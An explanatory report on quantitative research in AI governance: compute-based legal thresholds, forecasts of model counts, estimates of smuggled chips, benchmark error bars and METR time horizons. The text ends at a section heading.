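# Methods and standards of quantitative research in AI governance

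## What quantitative research in AI governance is and what makes it rigorous

AI governance is the study and practice of the laws, institutions and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It is related to AI safety, the technical work of making the systems themselves behave well. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, distinguished the two fields by saying that safety researchers ask how to build AI, while governance researchers study the institutions and settings around it. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, defines governance slightly more broadly, including norms and processes as well as laws.

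Quantitative research in AI governance has a number, a distribution or a statistical relation as its main result, and other people can repeat it by following the same procedure. Most research in the field is conceptual or qualitative instead. Conceptual researchers define terms, distinguish questions, build arguments and identify possible threats and policies. Qualitative researchers systematically study cases, interviews, documents or institutions, and explain what they find in words.

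Researchers can ask all three kinds of question about a single rule. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of very large models, and it measures size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that developers of models above 10^25 FLOP must, among other things, evaluate them and report incidents. A quantitative researcher might ask how many models the rule will cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028.

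A conceptual researcher would ask whether it makes sense to regulate compute at all. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a model's capabilities are an imperfect proxy for the danger it poses, and that compute is an even less direct one. The paper accepts using compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, but rejects using it to justify letting a risky activity go ahead.

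The qualitative question is how officials come to write such rules, and under what pressures. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) examined North Carolina before, during and after the release of its AI plan, using interviews and 49 public documents. The documents recorded what officials had decided but rarely the limits they worked under. The researchers got the idea of these limits from the interviews, then went back to the documents for traces of them, such as passages on short staffing and legal uncertainty. A researcher who had only counted things in the documents would probably not have known to look for those passages.

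The answers depend on one another. A forecast of 165 models is of little use to a reader who has concluded that compute measures the wrong thing. Even a simple count requires concepts. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) quantifies the evidence that public comments bring to US regulators, but its researchers first had to define the types of evidence and the ways a commenter can be related to it, and these choices affect the numbers. They interpreted the results by distinguishing "issue advocates", whose evidence narrows the policy choices, from "honest brokers", whose evidence widens them.

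### Outputs and users

Quantitative work in the field produces five main kinds of output.

| Output | Example question | Likely users |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How much does a face recognition system's error rate vary with skin type? | Regulators checking compliance; companies fixing a product |
| Causal effect | How much more can novices do with an AI model than without it? | Developers and agencies choosing safeguards |
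| Risk estimate | How likely is a given harm in a year, and how large would it be? | Safety agencies, insurers, company boards |
| Forecast | How many models will cross a legal threshold by 2028? | Legislators; agencies planning their staffing |
| Ranking | Which systems are fairest? Which research should get the next grant? | Buyers, funders |

Quantitative claims differ in how far they go beyond what anyone has observed. A measurement describes something the researcher has observed. A causal effect depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe directly. Risk estimates and forecasts concern events that have not happened yet, so they rest partly on assumptions. Ranking unlike things requires someone to choose weights.

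Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, described how a government could use such figures to test whether deployed systems conform to regulation, publish rankings that push companies to compete on fairness, compare its AI sector with other countries', steer research money, and get early warning of trouble. Several of these uses require quantitative forecasts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence for policy, along with harms that people have already suffered. The 

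right standard for such evidence is contested, and Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that setting it too high leads regulators to neglect some risks systematically.

### Five tests of rigour

Five tests separate a rigorous number from one that merely looks exact:

- Validity: does the number capture the thing that people take it to measure?
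- Reliability: does repeating the measurement give the same result?
- Stated uncertainty: does the researcher say how far off the number could be?
- Reproducibility: can somebody else get the number from the same data and method?
- Relevance to a decision: could the number change what anyone does?

*The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's guide to quality assurance, similarly tells government analysts to make their work repeatable, independent, grounded in reality, objective, uncertainty-managed and robust. Independence and objectivity concern the analyst more than the number, but they matter in AI governance because companies hold much of the data. Whittlestone and Clark feared that without active government involvement, industry would capture the standards for assessing AI and "mark their own work".

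Validity is the hardest of the five for AI because so many of the things people want to measure are abstract. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a four-level scheme from political science. Researchers start with a background concept, the loose set of meanings that a word carries. They narrow it to an explicit definition, build instruments that fit the definition (such as annotation guidelines or a classifier), and apply the instruments to get measurements. The paper's running example is text that demeans social groups. The researcher picks the groups and then the observable patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Human annotators count the patterns in each output, and the counts add up to a score.

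If a colleague notices that the chosen patterns leave out common slurs, the fault is in the definition, and more careful counting will not fix it. This is why Wallach and colleagues want to separate the conceptual debate (is this the right definition?) from the operational one (does the instrument match the definition?). People with no technical training, including members of the groups in question, can join the conceptual debate.

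*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists seven ways to probe validity, drawn from earlier work by Jacobs and Wallach. Face validity is whether a measure looks plausible, and content validity is whether it covers every relevant aspect of the concept. The colleague who spotted the missing slurs was checking face validity and found a gap in content validity. Convergent validity is whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, and predictive validity is whether it predicts related things. Consequential validity concerns what happens once people start using the measure. A measure that works for one purpose or population may fail for another, so researchers have to check validity again for each new purpose or population.

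Reliability is easier to establish than validity. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that people use together with AI, divides reliability into stability over time, consistency across different versions of a test, and agreement among the test's parts. Where people do the rating, researchers also check how well the raters agree. Annotators who get tired or read a phrase differently introduce random error, which shrinks when researchers average over more annotators. If the guidelines omit slurs, they introduce systematic error, which lowers the scores however many annotators there are. High reliability therefore doesn't prove validity, because annotators can agree perfectly on a score that is too low.

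A probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each value a quantity might take, is one of the main ways researchers state uncertainty. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts the number of models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028, with a 5th percentile of 45, a median of 81 and a 95th percentile of 148. This means the forecast gives a 90% chance that the number will be between 45 and 148. For the end of 2025, the 90% range was 3 to 11. These probabilities are conditional on the model behind the forecast. If developers changed how they train AI in a way the model does not account for, the true number could fall well outside the range.

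A confidence interval is a range, calculated from a sample, that estimates a value for the whole population. If a reader finds demeaning text in 40 of 100 randomly chosen outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the share among all outputs runs from about 30% to 50%. If researchers drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. The interval accounts only for chance differences between samples, so it does not widen when the definition of "demeaning" is bad.

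An analysis is reproducible if another analyst, given the same inputs, gets the same output, whereas reliability concerns measuring the world again. *The AQuA Book* allows for inexact matches when a method has a random element. Small choices matter a good deal in AI testing. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that evaluators who want comparable results have to attend to both the settings under which a model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them. Full openness also carries a risk in AI testing that it doesn't carry in most sciences. Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency among evaluators, but makes an exception for material such as test questions on chemical and biological weapons, which could help an attacker or leak into the training data of later models. An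 outsider cannot fully reproduce a result that depends on such questions.

The last criterion is relevance to a decision. Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, but resolving many uncertainties would not change what anyone does. The French evaluation institute INESIA, whose advice the AI Security Institute summarises, tells evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. An agency with enough staff to oversee 50 models could use the earlier forecast of 165 to argue for a bigger budget or a higher threshold, but the forecast would be no use to a legislator who would keep the rule whether it covered 50 models or 500.

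### A precise count of the wrong thing

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws, and the Secretary of Commerce to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws conflict with national policy. In a fact sheet supporting the order, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House said that state legislatures had introduced "over 1,000 different AI bills", creating a patchwork of rules. The same figure had been central to a dispute in Congress earlier that year over a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

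Steven Adler went through the bills for *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills* and found that roughly 40% did not seem to be about AI. Of those that were, roughly 90% imposed no specific requirements on AI developers. Roughly 80% of state bills of any kind never become law. At these rates, of 1,000 bills, about 600 would be about AI, 60 of those would impose specific requirements on developers, and about 12 of those would become law. The last step is shaky because it assumes that bills binding developers pass as often as other bills do. Adler concludes more loosely that perhaps 40 proposed bills a year, at most, matter for the development of the most advanced models.

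Dean Ball, who has criticised state AI laws since 2024 and so had no obvious motive to play them down, reached a similar estimate. In Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, Ball called the 1,000 figure factually accurate but added that only several dozen of the bills were "substantively regulatory".

The count is reliable and reproducible, since anyone who tallies introduced bills under the same broad definition will get a number near 1,000. But it is not a valid measure of the burden on AI companies. "Several dozen" is much closer to what the argument was about, but it depends on judgement, and two careful lawyers could disagree over which bills to include. Even that figure doesn't measure how much the laws conflict, which is what makes them a patchwork. Fifty compatible laws might trouble a company less than two that contradict each other. Adler asked critics to point to the contradictions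 directly, which doesn't require a bill count. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* cites a later tally of more than 1,500 bills.

Adler's 80% is also an example of a base rate, the share of cases in some group in which an event happens. If about 80% of state bills fail, the base rate of passage is about 20%, which is a reasonable first guess for a bill you know nothing else about. The group that supplies the rate is called the reference class, and choosing it is often the hardest part. When Ball wrote, New York's RAISE Act, a bill on catastrophic risks from advanced AI that later became law, had already passed both houses and was waiting for the governor. "Bills on a governor's desk" was therefore a far better reference class for it than "all state bills." No reference class fits advanced AI itself well. *Advanced AI Governance* records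 that some forecasters compare it with other research fields and ask how long those took to reach their goals, but there is plenty of room to dispute which fields to count.

### How the quantitative strand arose

Dafoe's 2018 agenda, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was mostly a list of conceptual and political questions. It divided the field into the technical landscape, the politics of AI, and the ideal institutions people might build if they could cooperate. In one short section, on assessing AI progress, Dafoe aimed to be "more precise and quantitative". He wanted researchers to measure the inputs to AI (computing power, talent, data, insight and money), model how they turn into progress, and use those models to forecast. At the time, experts made occasional predictions, missed by amounts that nobody measured, and perhaps revised their views informally. Dafoe proposed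 that researchers instead use competing theories to make many testable predictions. Accurate models would be useful for forecasting, and inaccurate ones would at least provide "hard evidence of our ignorance".

An appendix to Dafoe's agenda set standards for choosing what to forecast. Let E be an important event happening or coming close, and Y a forecasting target being met. A good target makes both P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) close to 1, so it is very likely to be met if the event has happened or is near, and very unlikely to be met otherwise. Targets that people can game fail this condition, because someone can meet them while the event is still far off. Dafoe also wanted targets specified so clearly that judges would never have to ask what the question meant. Their near-term probability should be not too far from 50%, because forecasters learn very little from a series of non-events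 that everyone expected. He also wanted skill on the short-range questions to indicate skill on long-range ones. This last standard is demanding, and the agenda does not show that any target meets it.

In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark made the case for the measurement half of the programme to governments. They argued that governments already used inflation figures to run economies and traffic data to plan roads, but for AI relied on convening experts, which was too slow and ad hoc. Their main example was face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems performed inconsistently across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found significant demographic disparities. Both were periodic audits. Whittlestone and Clark wanted monitoring, meaning the same measurement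 repeated over time, partly because companies keep updating their systems after an audit ends. Without it, they predicted, the gap between what companies and governments know would widen, and private funders would pay for measurement schemes that suit commercial interests.

Analysts at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, built a prototype that combined counts of scientific papers with scores on technical benchmarks to track three capabilities: re-identifying a person across cameras, recognising speakers, and generating images. They relied on experts in each subfield to interpret the figures, so this early quantitative work was partly qualitative.

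Epoch, now Epoch AI, was founded in 2022 to collect data on trends in machine learning and build quantitative models of when transformative AI might arrive. Its seven founders had backgrounds that included machine learning, statistics, economics and forecasting. Earlier that year they had published the training compute of more than 100 models, along with the dataset, so that others could check the trends or estimate their own. Other researchers now build on Epoch's data. The forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, for instance, implies 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, compared with 24 in Epoch's records.

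Governments have since moved some way towards what Whittlestone and Clark proposed. Nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In December 2025, as the UK government reported in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and in 2026 they completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators. That guidance covers how to test models, whereas Whittlestone and Clark had also asked governments to track where companies deploy AI across the economy and what harm it does.

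## Measuring computing power and setting legal thresholds

Training compute is probably more established in law than any other quantitative measure in AI governance, and it is one of the easier ones to calculate. It can be calculated with either of two formulas, and when a developer publishes enough information, an outsider can check one result against the other.

### Two ways to calculate it

The first formula counts operations. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, the word fragments in its training text. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

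training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The second formula starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's advertised speed that it reaches in practice. Chips fall short of that speed because they spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50%. Epoch prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually involves guessing this fraction.

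Meta published the inputs to both formulas for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula yields 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reports the same figure.

For the second, the model card on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page gives 30.84 million hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, or about 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed, in the number format Meta used, as 989 trillion operations per second. Meta achieved 380 to 430 trillion per chip, depending on the stage of training. At 400 trillion, the total is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 17% more than the first formula gives.

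Roughly half of the gap arises because the first formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. NVIDIA's figure for one sequence of 8,192 tokens is 9% higher than the formula's, and at that rate the whole run would have taken 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The rest probably comes from things that chip hours include and the token count doesn't, such as fine-tuning after the main run and time lost to breakdowns. Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone.

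The choice of calculation makes no legal difference, because every version puts the model well above 10^25 FLOP and well below 10^26. Even an outsider who knew only the chip hours and assumed 30–50% utilisation would have estimated between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### When the developer publishes nothing

Many developers publish neither parameter counts nor chip hours, so Epoch estimates their models' compute from scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It then uses the curve to find the compute that would produce the score of the model being estimated, and takes the median across benchmarks.

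Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known training compute of some models and then estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method put it at 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing it above the EU's threshold. Epoch doesn't use the method for "reasoning" models, which do extra computing while they answer, because their benchmark scores may relate to training compute differently. Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch makes something closer to an informed guess, based on which system's videos people prefer and how many chips the company has.

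Epoch labels its database entries as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, with 90% confidence. Even the narrowest of these ranges is wide for legal purposes. An estimate of 4 × 10^25 that could be off by a factor of three covers 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26, so the model could exceed the American threshold as well as the European one.

In mid-2025 Epoch listed 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative, and it could not rule out that another 22 models also exceeded that level. EU regulators should have better information, since developers must notify them when a model crosses the threshold.

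### The number in law

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission can revise this threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, without a new act of parliament, according to the law firm Freshfields. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds a lower threshold of 10^23 and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its powers include demanding access to a model and fining the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

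California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set their compute thresholds at 10^26 operations. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Both laws impose their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company could exceed the compute threshold and still avoid most of the requirements. A model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B is in the EU's stricter tier but below both state thresholds.

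### How many models cross the lines

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the source of the forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028, Kumar and Manning also gave figures for earlier years. These are their medians, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) |

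The forecast started with all the computing power that the world devotes to AI, which the researchers assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of 3.4, from an analysis of chip supply, and 6.3, from past training runs. The researchers gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, a choice they described as subjective. They then assigned 40% of the total to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training compute. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and counted the models above each threshold.

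When Kumar and Manning ran the model for 2020 to 2023, every observed count fell within the 90% range. They call this considerable evidence that the forecasts will hold, but the evidence seems weaker because they had fitted the model to data from the same years.

The forecast appears to fit later data. Epoch had counted 33 models by mid-2025, already within the range forecast for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, or between 10 and 80 depending on how investment develops. That is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts used the same Epoch dataset, so their agreement does not show that the data are accurate.

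The projections for the end of 2026 can soon be scored, but scoring them will be awkward because Epoch's list has no compute figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate model. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one because the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, while a regulator might count two.

A regulator that doesn't want its caseload to grow every year could set its compute threshold relative to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that about 15 new models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest, and that this number would stay roughly constant through 2028. Such a rule makes sense if the danger comes from being near the frontier, but if it comes from a model's absolute capabilities, the rule would release models from oversight just because someone had built a larger one.

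### Compute as a proxy for risk

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold over time. The errors in Epoch's method of estimating compute from test scores give a rough idea of the size of this effect. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, but Epoch's method estimated 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP from its scores, which is above it.

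Part of the reason may be distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama 3.1 models after their main training. The 70-billion-parameter version used about a sixth of the large model's compute and scored 83.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against the large model's 87.3. Applying the first formula to the small model leaves out all of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the large one.

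Reinforcement learning causes a similar problem. The model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and a formula based on the amount of training text leaves this out. Reasoning models also do more computing each time they answer a question, and training thresholds don't count it because it isn't training. Kumar and Manning expected training to take a falling share of AI computing, and one of their sources projected a share of 20% by the end of 2027.

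In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler present compute as an initial filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. They point out that compute correlates with capabilities and risks, that outsiders can verify it, and that it is available early. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before starting it, when there is no model yet to test.

Treating compute thresholds as a filter is a better answer to critics who think they catch too many models than to critics who think they catch too few. A harmless model caught by the filter undergoes an unnecessary evaluation, but a dangerous model that it misses may not be evaluated at all. Efficiency gains, distillation, reinforcement learning and run-time computing all lead to such misses. The EU has partial remedies. Providers of models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 floating-point operations still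 have basic duties, and the Commission could add a second trigger, such as an index of capabilities.

### Deciding what to count

A legal threshold gives developers a reason to count compute narrowly. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses its outputs to train a small one with 5 × 10^24. The small model is below the EU's threshold if only its own training counts, but above it, at 3.5 × 10^25, if the large model's training counts too.

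In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for counting everything the developer spent on the way to the final system. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model from which V3 had partly learned. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had published guidelines that would let developers leave out such teacher models. The European Commission's draft guidelines included them, and the final version (European Commission, 2025) has an annex on training compute.

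Casper and colleagues would allow two exemptions. Developers would not have to count the compute used to produce free, openly available models and data, unless they had released these themselves within about the previous six months. Without that condition, a company could publish a half-trained model and then continue training it without counting the compute already used. Developers would also not have to count compute used purely to reduce risks to society, such as by removing images of child abuse from training data, because counting it would discourage this work.

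The second exemption looks like the hardest rule to enforce. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse criminal requests may also make it better at following instructions in general, and the developer decides how to classify it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the problem and would require a written justification that an auditor can check, as part of an itemised report on all the compute used. Developers could estimate any compute they cannot measure, as long as the report explains how.

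They also want separate thresholds for compute and money. Paying people to write data is expensive but takes no computing, while generating it by machine is cheap but takes a lot, so a developer facing only one threshold could switch methods to stay below it. Their last principle is to update the thresholds and counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months. Legislatures usually work much more slowly than that, which is an argument for letting an agency set them.

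A regulator can partly check a developer's claims about computing power using data from cloud providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposed that companies renting out computing power estimate how much each customer uses. No single training run can use more than the customer's total, so a customer whose total is below the threshold cannot have crossed it on that company's machines. A customer who split a run between several providers could still exceed the threshold undetected.

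### Estimating smuggled chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers don't report what they ship, so researchers have to infer the total number of smuggled chips from the few known cases.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.) Epoch reached this figure using two methods, one tracking chips as they leave legal supply chains and the other tracking sales inside China.

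The first route begins with allegations in American indictments and in the press, which cover chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for almost 90% of that total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres.

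Epoch discounts the total for allegations that may be false or overstated, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters most. Epoch assumes that 25% of diverted chips are detected, with a range of 10–80% (a footnote gives 10–60%). Each known chip therefore represents ten diverted chips at a 10% detection rate and 1.25 at 80%. There is no direct evidence of the rate, so Epoch drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Using drug smuggling as the comparison instead would give a lower rate and a higher total. Epoch's choices give a median total of 530,000.

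The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists had found dozens of sellers, and Epoch assumes there were between 38 and 150 in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch then adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. This method gives a median of 700,000.

Epoch combines the two by averaging simulated results from each, which produces a narrower range than either has alone. The narrower range is reasonable to the extent that errors in the two methods are independent. But several of the same cases appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

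Other estimates also overlap, so they provide weaker confirmation than they appear to. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 online listings in China, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though its researchers called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Their model gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, compared with Epoch's 169,000, but Epoch took its 2024 assumptions about sellers from CNAS. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, also started from the CNAS figure.

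Trade statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. The comparison covers only one route, and some of the gap may have innocent causes, but it makes a very low total harder to believe.

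Even the low end of Epoch's range for smuggled computing power is about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, so the estimate is good enough to support spending more on enforcement. But the range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a secondary source of China's computing power or the main one, since at the high end smuggled chips make up more than half of the total. Smuggling's share also depends on which total is used. Epoch's median is about a third of the computing power inside China, but less than a quarter of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a total that includes chips Chinese companies use remotely in other countries.

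Some decisions don't require an estimate of the total amount smuggled. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, traced smuggling routes that are still active, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. An agency deciding where to send its inspectors would probably learn more from these routes than from a narrower range for the total.

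## Measuring what AI systems can do

Legislators use training compute as a stand-in for capabilities because it is easier to measure. To measure capabilities directly, researchers usually give a model a set of tasks and report how many it gets right. Going from that score to a claim such as "this model can do a day of an engineer's work" takes several more steps, each of which can introduce errors.

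### Error bars on a test score

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly. The questions are a sample of all those the test's writers could have asked, and a different 500 would probably have produced a slightly different score. The standard error estimates how far a score typically falls from the true value because of this luck of the draw. For a share p of n questions,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

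If a model answers 80% of a benchmark's 500 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side, from 76.5% to 83.5%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many tests include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Suppose the 500 questions cover 100 passages, with five questions on each. If the correlation between answers about the same passage is 0.5, the variance is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the standard error rises to 3.1 points. The test is then about as informative as 167 independent questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found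 that this correction more than tripled the standard error on some popular tests.

Testing two models on the same questions reduces the uncertainty in the difference between their scores. Suppose one model scores 80% on 500 questions and another scores 77%. If the scores came from separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 2.6 points, and the three-point gap could easily be chance. But when both models answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so much of the sampling error cancels out. The standard error then depends mainly on how many questions only one model answered correctly. If only the first model was right on 35 questions and only the second on 20, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and the gap is just large enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

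Miller recommends both adjustments. Evaluators can also ask each question several times, which averages out the randomness in a model's answers but not the luck in the choice of questions. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain and is usually the one that matters for policy. Few test developers follow this kind of advice. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

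### METR's time horizon

A score of 80% means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the questions were. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses difficulty as the time a task takes people. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

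Here t is the time the task takes people, β is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of completing the task.

For a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, the formula gives an 86% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour one. The chance reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less, so a manager who needs dependable work should not rely on the model for two-hour tasks. The horizon also does not measure how long the model itself works, since it may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

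The time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR estimated a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, which was near the most that METR's tasks could measure. When a model succeeds at almost every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its chance of success drops to 50%. In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

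The human times are less certain than the formula implies. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and estimates a time for tasks that nobody completed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

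The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend up or down without changing its slope. But a bias that grows with task length could change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. If METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent models would seem to have improved less than they did.

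Progress can be uneven even when the doubling time is steady. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbed steadily. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new estimates also predicted the results of held-out tests better, which is a good reason to prefer them. But they still convert success on METR's tasks into human time, so an employer can't use them to determine how a model would do on other work.

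Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems would do much worse in real work than on benchmarks. Naam compared time horizons at 80% success with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own employees' use of AI. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the benchmark-based figures were extrapolated from a different index rather than measured by METR. But even a much smaller gap would matter to a government using the horizon to predict effects on jobs.

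Models are much easier to train and test on work that a computer can check automatically, such as code. A benchmark made of such tasks will therefore probably overstate how good models are at other work. METR's new tasks give some support to this worry. In one, models had to design evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

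### The Epoch Capabilities Index

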